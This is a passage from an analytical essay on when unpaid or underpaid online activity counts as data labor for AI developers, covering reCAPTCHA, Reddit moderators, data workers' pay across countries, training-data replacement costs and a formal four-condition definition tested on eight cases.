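That precedent fits only in part. It concerned people who already had paid jobs, where the extra seconds were negligible compared with the working day. Google was not paying its visitors for any other work, and it collected seconds from a great many of them. If ten million visitors each spend five seconds on the unknown word, together they do almost 14,000 hours of transcription, worth about $139,000 at $10 an hour. Each visitor's share is 1.4 cents, which is too little to be worth paying out, but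 Google would otherwise have had to hire people to do those 14,000 hours of work.

Corley weighed the few seconds against the benefits to users, which included Gmail and better versions of Google Maps and Google Books. But typing the known word would have been enough to let users into Gmail, so typing the extra word as well perhaps gave them slightly better maps but no other benefit.

The decision also doesn't establish that typing the word wasn't a service. California's consumer law covers goods and services that businesses supply to consumers, and Corley found that the reCAPTCHA program was neither. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets her ruling to mean that completing a CAPTCHA is neither a good nor a service. But she was deciding whether Google supplied a good or service, not whether the visitor did.

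Apart from its small size, typing the unknown word looks a lot like work. Google chose the task, and the visitor would rather have skipped it but had to do it to get in, much as the Alamo associates had to work to eat. By Jonker's dinner test it still isn't work, because five seconds is too short to count as being busy. The short duration seems a better reason for not paying her than for denying that she did something for Google.

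### What moderators' hours would cost

Reddit's moderators are volunteers who spend hours running its forums, removing posts that break the rules and settling disputes. Li and colleagues count content moderation as data labor.

Three of those researchers, Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor, had already estimated what it was worth in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022). They used private logs of each action moderators took, and a regression model that allowed for differences between groups in the data, to estimate moderators' time across the whole site. They found that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At the median hourly rate for comparable moderation services in the United States, that came to $3.4 million a year, which implies a rate of about $20 an hour.

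The figure is a minimum because logs record only actions. They leave out the time a moderator spends reading a thread and deciding to do nothing, or arguing with other moderators about a new rule. The price is what it would cost to buy similar hours elsewhere, but paid staff might do the job differently. A gardening forum's moderator uses her knowledge of the subject and the people to decide what belongs there, while a contractor would probably apply a rulebook.

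Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, almost 18 times the $3.4 million. The two sums come from different years, and Google is paying for posts, which moderators mostly didn't write. But the posts would be worth less if nobody had removed the spam. We can use an hourly price to estimate the cost of replacing the moderators, but it gives little indication of how much of Reddit's income depends on them.

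It is less clear whether Reddit's moderators are volunteers in the ordinary sense. They choose their forums and mostly write their own rules, and many would say they do the work for the members. But Reddit has some control over them. When moderators made more than 8,000 forums private in 2023, Reddit warned those who kept their forums closed that it could replace them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* describes the closures as a protest against Reddit's relationships with AI companies, though the immediate cause was new fees that threatened the independent apps many moderators relied on.

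Li and colleagues mention that moderators have also negotiated with Reddit as a group for better moderation tools. This resembles collective action by employees, who commonly ask for changes that make their work easier.

### When the use changes

People who accept one use of their work may object to another. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Huffington Post's bloggers said on appeal that they had thought they were writing for a public service that supported liberal causes. They said they would have contributed nothing if they had known that the site was making itself attractive to a large media company. The appeals court replied in December 2012 that they had not alleged this in their complaint. It therefore did not decide what a site owes people when it uses their work for a purpose other than the one they wrote for.

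Many contributors to online communities are now in a similar position. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Some users deleted or overwrote their answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. The programmers had published their answers under a Creative Commons license, which lets anyone reuse the text, even for profit, if they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. An author can't withdraw the license.

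Wikipedia uses the same kind of license. Reddit's users instead give the company broad rights over what they post, which let it sell AI developers access to their posts.

Most of these people agreed in legal terms, but to general wording, often years before anyone trained a chatbot. A programmer who allowed commercial reuse of her answer in 2012 was probably thinking of someone who might copy it into a manual with her name on it. Using it to train a chatbot that gives the same answer without her name, and draws visitors away from the site, is quite different.

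In the reCAPTCHA case, Corley asked whether the person would have acted differently if she had known. Someone who wants an email account almost certainly would not, but a long-standing contributor might. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* gives examples from interviews of about an hour each with 12 people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. One of them, called Sabrina in the paper, moderates an online community without pay and knows from her other job as a researcher that AI developers use its content. She calls herself "a reluctant participant in this". She says many of her fellow moderators don't think about it.

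Some workers were reluctant even though they were paid. Katie labeled data on Amazon Mechanical Turk until a task with photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. Fiona moderated content under a contract but had not realized that her work was training an AI system. Falen, a mental health specialist who labels data for a company, was satisfied with the arrangement. She knew the purpose of her work and could refuse a session she found too distressing.

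A sample of 12, recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, can't show how common these feelings are. The interviews do suggest that agreeing to a use and being paid for it don't always go together. Katie was paid but lacked the information, while Sabrina has it but isn't paid and has no way to refuse.

A later use of someone's contribution can wrong her without turning what she did into labor. Suppose a woman bakes cakes for a school fair, and the school sells half of them to a supermarket. She may well be angry, and the school should have asked her. But her complaint is about permission, because she was baking for the fair and the later sale doesn't make her the supermarket's baker.

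Next year's cakes would be different, because she would know about the supermarket. People who post publicly online today can likewise expect developers to copy their posts, since OpenAI's crawler was still collecting web pages in May 2026. Sabrina rejects the argument that people who keep posting have consented, because her only alternative is to leave a community that means a great deal to her. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Alamo*, that people with little bargaining power would say they had volunteered because they had no good alternative.

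Contributors have done better in court when they could claim a right other than the right to a wage. Corley compared Rojas-Lozano's case with *Fraley v. Facebook*, in which users objected that Facebook had changed its terms and then used their names, photographs and "likes" in advertisements to their friends. The judge in that case let their claims go ahead. California law gives people a right over the commercial use of their identity and attaches a value to it, whereas Rojas-Lozano had cited no law that put a value on typing a word.

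### Labor or gift

To make a gift, a person must choose to give it and intend it for someone. The Wikipedia editor in case 5 picks her own article, works when she likes and publishes under a license that lets anyone use the text. Her evening's work is a gift to readers, and it remains one if an AI developer trains on the article, although she may reasonably feel that the developer should give something back.

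Free participation becomes labor when a company sets the task, would otherwise have to pay somebody to do it, and can make people do it by withholding something they want. Typing the unknown word in a reCAPTCHA meets all three conditions, though on a very small scale. The work of AOL's hosts clearly met the first condition and probably met the other two to some degree, since AOL could take away their accounts and their place in the community. Their work could count as labor even though they enjoyed it and received no wage. Reddit's moderators fall in between. They work mostly for the members of their forums, but they also work for Reddit to the extent that it tells them what to do and can replace them if they refuse.

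By the same standard, the plumber who answered a forum question in 2014 was not working for the AI developer that copied her answer, because the developer had asked her for nothing. She wrote the answer for a person with a leaking valve and for anyone else with the same problem. If she has a claim against the developer, it is for copying her answer without permission.

The plumber's next answer could be different. A site that sells its archive to AI developers has a reason to keep members answering questions. If it starts asking members for particular answers because developers want them, and makes their standing on the site depend on supplying them, it will get from her for free what Mercor pays specialists by the hour to write.

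## What counts as unpaid or underpaid

Calling someone unpaid or underpaid means comparing what she got with some amount she should have got. People who argue about pay for data often disagree about that amount without noticing. One way to judge whether the plumber is underpaid for her forum answers is to ask what specialists earn for writing similar ones, but other ways can give very different results.

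### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What pay below it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A legal minimum or a living wage | The payer may be breaking the law, or the person can't live on the work | What the work is worth to the payer |
| The pay of comparable work | The payer gives this person less than others get for the same thing | Whether the others get enough |
| What the contribution adds to revenue | The payer keeps part of what the person's work brings in | How much time or effort the work took |
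| The cost of replacing the contribution | The payer has saved the price of hiring someone else | Whether the payer would have hired anyone at that price |

A legal minimum wage is the least that a government allows employers to pay. A living wage covers rent, food and other basic needs where the worker lives. Both are rates for time, so they suit someone who labels pictures for six hours a day but are nearly useless for a search click. At $7.25 an hour, the U.S. federal minimum, a one-second click would earn the user a fifth of a cent. Legal minimums also usually protect only employees, and labeling platforms tend to treat their workers as independent contractors.

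Comparable pay is a natural benchmark for anyone who accepts Reid's third-person criterion, since a task that others do for money has a going rate. But the going rate may be too low. If one company hires nearly all the labelers in a town and pays each of them $3 an hour, comparing their wages with one another won't show whether they are underpaid.

Economists prefer to judge underpayment by comparing pay with what a contribution adds to revenue. Competition between buyers should bring the two close together, so a lasting gap suggests monopsony. With data, it is hard to choose whose contribution to measure, because one person's data can add almost nothing even when the data of a large group is worth a great deal.

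The estimate that Reddit's moderators do $3.4 million worth of work a year is based on replacement cost. Replacement cost measures a real saving only if the company would otherwise have paid for the replacement. Suppose a woman likes to play her violin outside a café every evening, and a professional would charge the owner $200 a night. If he would never have hired one, he has gained some pleasant music but hasn't saved $200.

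### Whether a free service is pay

The woman who wrote the bicycle repair guide got nothing from the AI developer that copied it, so her work was unpaid. People who use search engines, social networks and chatbots do get something in return, which may be worth a lot to them.

There are good reasons to count free services as pay. Pay doesn't have to be money, and the Supreme Court treated the Alamo associates' food and shelter as wages. The services cost money to run, and companies wouldn't give them away if they got nothing back. Users may also be better off with free services than with cash. Suppose a search engine is worth $300 a year to a woman, and her searches are worth $10 a year to the company. If a law forced the company to pay her the $10, it might start charging her $50 a year for the service, leaving her $40 a year worse off.

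However, the service doesn't vary with how much data a person gives. Someone who corrects a chatbot one more time gets nothing extra for it, unlike a warehouse worker who is paid for each extra hour.

Free access to Facebook or ChatGPT isn't payment for users' posts or conversations, because they would have the service anyway. Someone who never posts on Facebook can still use it, and someone who opts out of having ChatGPT's developer train on her conversations can still use ChatGPT. A defender of free services can reply that fixed pay is common, and a salaried teacher does earn the same in a week when she marks 60 essays as in a week when she marks 30. But she loses her salary if she stops teaching.

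Some companies, including a number of European news sites, give free access to people who accept tracking and charge those who refuse. If the charge is €5 a month, a reader who accepts tracking saves €5 a month, and it is reasonable to call that a price for her data.

Services that learn a person's tastes are another partial exception, because a subscriber who rates more films gets better recommendations. She gets this return when the company uses her ratings to recommend films to her, but not when it uses them to choose films for other people.

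Paying customers supply data too. If a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot whose developer also trains on her conversations, her $20 has already bought the service. The developer could answer that it would charge $22 without the conversations, as Farboodi and Veldkamp's view of barter implies. She can't check this unless the developer offers both prices.

Another drawback of payment in kind is that the payer decides what form it takes. Mining companies used to pay workers partly in goods from a company store, at prices the company set, and many countries now limit how much of a wage an employer may pay in goods. A user of a free service is freer than those miners because she can usually leave, but she can't exchange a better search engine for something she needs more.

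The chatbot user in case 7 is therefore unpaid for her correction, though she may still gain more from the company than she gives it, depending on how much work she does. If the correction takes her half a minute, it would be worth 38 cents even at $45 an hour, and the chatbot is probably worth far more to her than that. Someone who moderates a forum for five hours a week would earn $5,200 a year at $20 an hour, the rate researchers used for Reddit's moderators. Free access to the forum is hardly worth that much, so a moderator who is content with the arrangement probably enjoys the work or cares about the members.

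### Unpaid hours in paid jobs

Many data workers are paid for only part of their working time. The advocacy group TechEquity and a union of workers at Google's parent company surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 in depth for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report. The median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

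If a worker with median pay and hours also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, she earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. That is well above the federal minimum wage, but several states require employers to pay more than $15. Her pay could be illegally low in one state and legal in another, or perhaps legal in both if she is a contractor.

The workers were more clearly underpaid by the living-wage benchmark. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 86% worried about paying their bills.

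Communications Workers of America also lists unpaid training among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet. If a worker spends two unpaid hours learning the instructions for a task that then pays her for four hours at $15, she has really earned $10 an hour. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its 160 respondents may not be typical of all American data workers, but there is evidence of unpaid waiting elsewhere too. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from Mindrift, a company that recruits freelancers to train AI, between mid-March and mid-July 2025. The advertisements didn't mention that Mindrift did not guarantee work, and many recruits waited weeks or months without a task.

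Sometimes workers get no pay for work they have finished. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article from the magazine In These Times, Krista Pawloski, who began labeling photographs on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2008, recalls that clients could deny that a worker had done a job and refuse to pay. This is the clearest case of unpaid data labor, because the worker did what the client asked and expected to be paid.

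### Local and foreign wages

Data workers can earn a good hourly wage by local standards and still make too little to live on. *Data Work in Egypt* surveyed several hundred data workers there and found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour, compared with a national average of $1.01. But they averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and earned $58.76 a month, while Egypt's minimum wage is about $147. At 40 hours a week, the same rate would bring in about $211 a month, more than both the minimum wage and the average salary of about $195.

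So the Egyptian workers are not underpaid per hour by local standards, but they can't get enough hours to live on, or must fit the work around another job, as nearly half do. Many also earn less than the average. Almost half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month.

Comparing them with data workers elsewhere changes the result again. The Egyptian researchers cite a 2018 International Labour Organization survey in which 3,500 data workers in 75 countries earned an average of $4.43 an hour, more than three times the Egyptian rate. One Egyptian worker claimed that tasks paying him $20 paid $450 overseas. If clients get equally good labels from both places, this looks like unequal pay for the same work. A client could reply that every industry pays more where living costs are higher, though living costs don't differ by a factor of 20.

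Many data workers in Kenya work full-time for outsourcing companies rather than through a platform. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to survey 81 people, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about salary, 47 earned $500 a month or less, including five who earned under $100. Kenya's average is $590. Of the 62 who answered a question about hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. The union distributed the questionnaire, and 83% of the respondents no longer had a job, so people with grievances may have been more likely to reply.

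Average pay may also be too low a standard for work that most people would find disturbing. Employers often have to pay more for unpleasant or dangerous jobs. Of the 63 moderators who answered a question about problems, 54 reported high emotional stress. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which demands better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. According to Koebler, the workers it represents often earn a few dollars a day.

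Venezuela shows that the legal minimum wage can be a poor benchmark for underpayment. Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* reports that data workers there earned $15 to $60 a week, and about $20 on average, during the hyperinflation and the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers told them in March 2021 that the minimum wage was worth about $1 a month, while a university survey cited in Posada's *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024) put it at just under $20 a month. A data worker who made $20 a week therefore earned at least four times the legal minimum, and perhaps 87 times. Yet some Venezuelans earned as little as 50 cents an hour, according to *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview with Posada, and the median American data worker earns 30 times that.

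Workers also lost part of their pay to fees. Platforms paid them through services such as PayPal and Airtm, and they then had to change digital dollars into bolivars, often through local brokers, with each intermediary taking a fee. Scale AI's platform Remotasks ran a program in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021 that offered a minimum hourly wage, training and bonuses. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro used the company's own records and found that it capped paid hours and had unclear rules for bonuses and penalties.

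People can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the Venezuelans were underpaid. A platform can point out that workers chose its tasks because the tasks paid better than any other local work. Data work was the main income of three-quarters of Venezuelan data workers, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), and losing it would have hurt them badly. In *Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) argues that the platforms are extractive and depend on inequality within and between countries. The book draws on interviews with 38 data workers, web traffic and clients' instructions, according to an excerpt, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026).

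The disagreement is about whether to compare the wage with what the worker would have earned otherwise or with what the buyer could have afforded. A woman who sells her car for $500 because she needs medicine that day is better off for the sale, but a buyer who knows the car is worth $5,000 has still taken advantage of her. Similarly, the platforms benefited from how little Venezuelans would accept, even though they did not cause Venezuela's crisis.

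Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, explains why pay stays low even when the companies at the top of the supply chain are rich. AI developers buy data work from outside contractors, so they don't have to set wages or supervise workers. The contractors compete on price, which pushes wages down wherever the work is done. Families, other employers and the informal economy then cover part of the workers' living costs. For example, an Egyptian who does data work in the evening can accept a low rate partly because her daytime job pays most of her rent. By this reasoning, people outside the AI industry partly subsidize the low price of data work.

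### Highly paid experts

Professionals who write and judge training data in their own field are at the top of the pay range. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes Katya, a writer who had moved into content marketing and lost her work to ChatGPT. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, at least 90 times what the worst-paid Venezuelans earned. The advertisement led her to Mercor, which says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. After installing required monitoring software, she joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging the answers.

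The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. If she worked eight hours each day at $45 an hour, she made $720, which is good pay for two days but not an income she could rent an apartment on. As in Egypt, the hourly rate was fine and the number of hours was the problem. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about the book, the host notes that this kind of insecure contract is spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

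Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of these people may have had better choices than others, so the same $45 could be fair pay for one person but an amount another accepted out of desperation.

None of the four benchmarks accounts for the possibility that a worker is helping to eliminate her own job. In the American survey, 36% thought they were training AI to replace them. One could argue that Katya should be paid extra for this risk, as a firm might charge more to teach its methods to a competitor, but only a large group of experts could expect to get much extra. If Katya alone refused the project, somebody else would take it and the chatbot would improve anyway, so she would lose $720 without protecting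 anyone's job.

### The end of Mechanical Turk and a new treaty

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for data work, on September 30, 2026, after more than two decades and with about a month's notice. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, and that most of those she encountered learned of the closure from one another. She had relied on it as a full-time job after an illness. Low pay had always been common there. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew study that found more than half of workers there earned less than $7.25 an hour.

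Workers who had relied on the platform were not entitled to the notice or severance pay that many countries require for employees. On June 12, 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted its first binding treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm, and applies to online work such as labeling data and moderating content. It requires governments to make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they do the work and are paid. Classification matters for the first benchmark because it usually determines whether a minimum wage applies.

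Some of the treaty's protections apply to contractors too, including the right to bargain collectively. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and Human Rights Watch has urged governments to do so quickly. It covers people who work through labor platforms, so it doesn't protect someone whose search clicks or forum posts a company uses.

### What the training text would cost

People who write text that ends up in training data have no hourly rate to compare with a benchmark. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write it again from scratch. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and used two assumptions. A writer produces 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of a dataset is then

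C = (W / 1,800) × $3.85

where W is the number of words. A trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. A 2,000-word blog post costs about $4 and a 70,000-word novel $150.

Even at these rates, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. Kandpal and Raffel give the usual range as 10 to 1,000 times, with GPT-4 at 300 and DeepSeek-V3 above the range at 6,000. Many recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

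The method deliberately underestimates the cost of writing. It assumes a speed of 30 words a minute, which leaves a writer no time to think, look anything up or revise. Kandpal and Raffel calculate that writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 by their method. Its publisher invested $32 million in the fifteenth edition, not counting printing, which is about 370 times as much.

In other ways, the estimate may be too high. It counts a page of spam at the same price per word as a page of an encyclopedia, and it assumes that a developer would want all of the text even if it had to pay, when it would use less. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, so a developer might manage with a quarter of the words. The ratios also depend on the cost of training. If a developer trains for a tenth of the price,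 the ratio becomes ten times as large, though the writers have done no more work.

Another question is how many times a writer should be paid for the same work. If ten developers trained on a blog post and each owed its full cost, the author would receive ten times what the post cost to write, and she may already have earned money from it through advertising or a salary.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that learning from a text is not the same as using up someone's labor. They imagine a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's products faster and gets a raise. Nobody thinks she owes the blogger part of it. This is a good objection to the idea that anyone who benefits from a text owes its author the cost of writing it. It is weaker when a chatbot answers questions that used to bring readers to the blog, because the engineer doesn't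 draw other readers away.

They also acknowledge that if developers had to pay for every text, only the richest could afford to train large models. They suggest that developers instead pay writers royalties, a share of revenue over time. Royalties would require records of who wrote each page, and most web pages don't include that information in a form software can read.

Replacement cost is therefore better evidence of how much human effort went into the text than of what developers owe for it. OpenAI lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, or very roughly 7.5 trillion words. By this method, those words would cost about $16 billion if people had written all of them.

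### One answer, two benchmarks

Two benchmarks for the same piece of writing can be far apart, as with the plumber's forum answer. Suppose it is 300 words long and took her 20 minutes. A data company that hired her to write the same answer at $45 an hour would pay her $15.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 7.5 trillion words, including hers, and wants to know what her answer adds to its revenue. Her 300 words are one part in 25 billion. If the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, leaving out her answer raises the error by half its share of the text, or 0.000000002%. If each 1% increase in error would cost the developer $10 million a year, her answer is worth 2 cents a year.

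Comparable work thus pays 750 times what the answer adds in a year. The two would be equal only if a 1% increase in error cost the developer $7.5 billion a year. The calculation treats all words alike, so an answer to a question that hardly anyone else has covered could be worth much more.

Bargaining as a group would narrow the gap only slightly. If the writers of 90% of the text withdrew it together, the developer would lose almost 10 cents a year for every 300 words, which is five times what the plumber could ask for alone but still far below $15. At $15, the whole training set would cost $375 billion, so the developer would buy much less text and might not buy the plumber's.

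## A formal definition tested on eight cases

The price of the plumber's forum answer, whether $15 or 2 cents, doesn't determine whether she was working for anyone when she wrote it. Computing researchers, economists, statisticians and philosophers have each supplied part of a test for that. The parts fit into a single definition, but the combination is a reconstruction that none of them has proposed.

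### Four conditions

1. Record: the activity leaves a record that would not otherwise exist.
2. Use: someone else uses the record in production, or collects it for that purpose.
3. Delegation: the record consists of something the person makes for other people, and a paid worker could have made it instead.
4. Extra activity: the person does something beyond what her own ends require, because the collector wants the record.

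The record and use conditions come from Li and colleagues' working definition, with "production" replacing "capital generation" so that use by a charity or government also counts.

The use condition includes collection because companies don't always use what they collect. ISWGNA excludes from the production boundary any data that its owner never uses in production, which is reasonable for measuring an economy. But a baker has still worked if the shop throws her bread away. The employees whose keystrokes Meta collected can therefore meet the condition even if Meta never trained a model on the keystrokes.

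The delegation condition is Margaret Reid's third-person criterion with one restriction, which excludes the driver in case 4. She produces a ride for herself but doesn't make the record of her position and speed for anyone.

The extra-activity condition combines two ideas, both of which suggest comparing what a person does with what she would have done anyway. Philosophers often connect work with effort, in the sense of doing something one could have left undone. Statisticians distinguish between paying people for permission to observe them and paying them for specific actions.

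### What the person would have done anyway

Let a* be what a person would do if nobody recorded anything, and let a be what she does in fact. The labor is then the difference:

L = a − a*

For the baseline, it is better to suppose that the company already has the same information from another source. The feed is then as good as before, but the company has no reason to record the viewer or ask her for anything. A feed that recorded nothing would also be a worse feed, so a viewer might leave early for reasons unrelated to work.

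Suppose a woman spends 60 seconds buying a concert ticket, plus ten seconds on an image test that also produces training labels. Without the labeling, the website would still have needed a four-second check to keep out automated programs. Then a* takes 64 seconds, a takes 70, and she has done six seconds of labor. At $15 an hour, that labor is worth 2.5 cents.

Now suppose she spends an hour scrolling through videos. She watches what she feels like watching, and would have watched the same videos if the platform had already known her tastes. The platform asks her once whether she enjoyed a video, and she spends five seconds answering, so L is five seconds. The ten-second test contains slightly more labor than the hour of scrolling, though a company probably learns far more about her from the hour.

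"Because the collector wants the record" describes a cause, which the person doing the task need not know about. The ticket buyer may not know that anyone trains on her answers, but she spends the six seconds because Google wanted labels.

Some differences between a and a* shouldn't count as labor. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline similar to a*, a "naive" user who responds to each song or video in whatever way suits her best at that moment. A "strategic" user also considers what the recommendation algorithm will learn from her. Nearly half of the participants said they behave strategically on real platforms, and some ignore things they like so that they won't see too many similar ones. Ignoring those things keeps information out of the record, which doesn't serve the company. Someone who presses "like" to get better songs adds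 to the record, but for her own benefit, like cooking her own dinner. The ticket buyer's labels are of no use to her, and her ticket is a reward for supplying them. So the labor is the part of the difference that helps make the record for someone else.

Time is sometimes a poor measure of the difference. Let u be how well an action serves the person's own ends, leaving out any reward from the collector. Then the cost to her is

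c = u(a*) − u(a)

A factory worker who has to wear a hot camera for a shift spends no extra time at work, so measuring c in minutes gives zero, even though c is greater than zero.

### Three definitions and eight verdicts

The conditions can be combined into a broad, a middle or a narrow definition. The broad one requires only a record and its use. The middle one also requires either delegation or extra activity. The narrow one comes closest to ordinary employment. In addition to a record and its use, it requires that the collector direct the activity and that the person expect pay for it.

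| Case | Delegation | Extra activity | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. reCAPTCHA solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Searcher | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Driver | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Wikipedia editor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Journalist | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Chatbot user | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the developer keeps the exchange for training | Sometimes | No |
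| 8. Recorded employee | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |

The middle definition accepts either delegation or extra activity because some clear cases of work meet only one of these conditions. Suppose a drug company asks a patient with a rare illness to write down her symptoms every evening. She meets the extra activity condition because she wouldn't have kept the diary otherwise, but she fails the delegation condition because nobody else could supply her symptoms. The Wikipedia editor meets only the delegation condition, since an encyclopedia could pay someone else to make the same correction, but she would have made it even if no AI company had wanted the text.

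The data worker labels pictures for the money. If the formula counted earning that money as one of her own ends, none of her work would be extra, so the formula leaves out the collector's rewards. Without the job she wouldn't have drawn boxes around bicycles, so her whole shift is labor.

The searcher clicks the fourth result because it looks like the answer to her question. She would have clicked it even if the search company kept no log, and she doesn't choose it for anyone else, so the click isn't data labor. If the company asks whether the page was helpful, and she answers after finding what she needed, the few seconds she spends answering do count. Likewise, the driver does no data labor until she presses a button to answer the map's prompt about whether an accident is still blocking the road.

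The reCAPTCHA solver does a task that Google set, so she fails the narrow definition only because she doesn't expect pay.

The middle definition counts the Wikipedia editor's gift to readers as work, but it doesn't make anyone her employer.

The journalist is working, and another journalist could have written the article that the crawler copies. But she wrote it for her newspaper, and would have spent the same hours writing the same article if no AI developer existed, so L is zero for the developer. The delegation condition can show that a person is working but not for whom, while the extra-activity condition ties the work to a particular collector.

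Her position would change if her newspaper licensed its archive and her editor began asking for long background articles because the developer paid well for them. She would then write articles she wouldn't otherwise have written and would be working partly for the developer, as a welder at a parts supplier works partly for the car company that orders the parts. She would still have only one employer, and the developer would still owe payment to the newspaper.

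### Correcting a chatbot

Whether a correction is labor depends on what the user needs it for. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the tax office, and the draft gives the wrong deadline. She types in the right date because she needs a correct letter. She would have done this whether or not the developer kept the conversation, so the middle definition doesn't count her correction as labor.

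Another woman only wants to know the deadline. She gets the wrong date, finds the right one on the tax office's website, and goes back to tell the chatbot. She gains nothing from the 15 seconds this takes, but later users might, and a paid worker could have supplied the same correction. She meets the delegation condition. If she went back because the chatbot had asked her to rate its answer, she meets the extra-activity condition too.

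OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to make this kind of judgment, according to Cox. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates several answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT less likely to flatter people. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

A contractor who marks down an answer for a wrong tax deadline may teach a model the same thing as a user who corrects it for free. The user's prompt is harder to classify. Contractors need users' questions to have anything to review, and developers also pay people to write questions for chatbots. But the user asks her question to get an answer and would have asked it anyway. Under the middle definition, the contractor works on the conversation for as long as the task lasts, and the user works for 15 seconds or not at all.

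Most users probably aren't thinking about the developer when they write. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations, and some prompts ask ChatGPT to keep their contents private. People who write that almost certainly aren't trying to help train a model. If users knew about the reviewers, some would presumably write less, and a would then be less than a*.

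These users' complaint is about privacy. OpenAI removes usernames and runs conversations through software that looks for personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers sometimes also see a summary of a user's past chatbot use, which can include where she lives. She can object to all of this without claiming that she was working.

Developers could roughly estimate how many corrections are for other people. A user who corrects a date and then asks for a new version of the letter probably needed the correction herself, while one who corrects it and leaves probably didn't. This would misclassify people who leave for other reasons, such as annoyance, but would show whether corrections for others make up 5% of the total or half.

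### Recording people at work

Meta's tracking program is close to a pure case of recording that adds no work. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a Reuters report, the software ran in a list of work applications and sometimes took screenshots. An internal memo told employees that they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". If that was accurate, the recording added nothing to their work, and a and a* were the same. The middle definition therefore doesn't count the recording as data labor, even though the employees were working for Meta.

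The recording did create a little extra activity. From June, employees could pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time while they handled something sensitive, Business Standard reports. They had worried about passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. But pausing keeps data out of the record, so it doesn't count as labor either. Meta suspended the program later in June and has said that taking part would be optional if it came back.

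This result is consistent with the petition that many employees signed against the program. They objected to losing their privacy and perhaps their jobs, and neither objection depends on having done extra work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* points out that Meta has long monitored the clicks and pauses of people who use Facebook and Instagram. The middle definition gives the same result for the employee and the Facebook user, since neither does anything extra to produce the record. The employee still has the stronger complaint, because she is less free to refuse.

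Meta's longer-term plan would lead to a different result. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve". An employee who spends an hour a day correcting an agent so that it learns from her would meet even the narrow definition, because she does something she wouldn't otherwise do, on her employer's instructions and for her salary.

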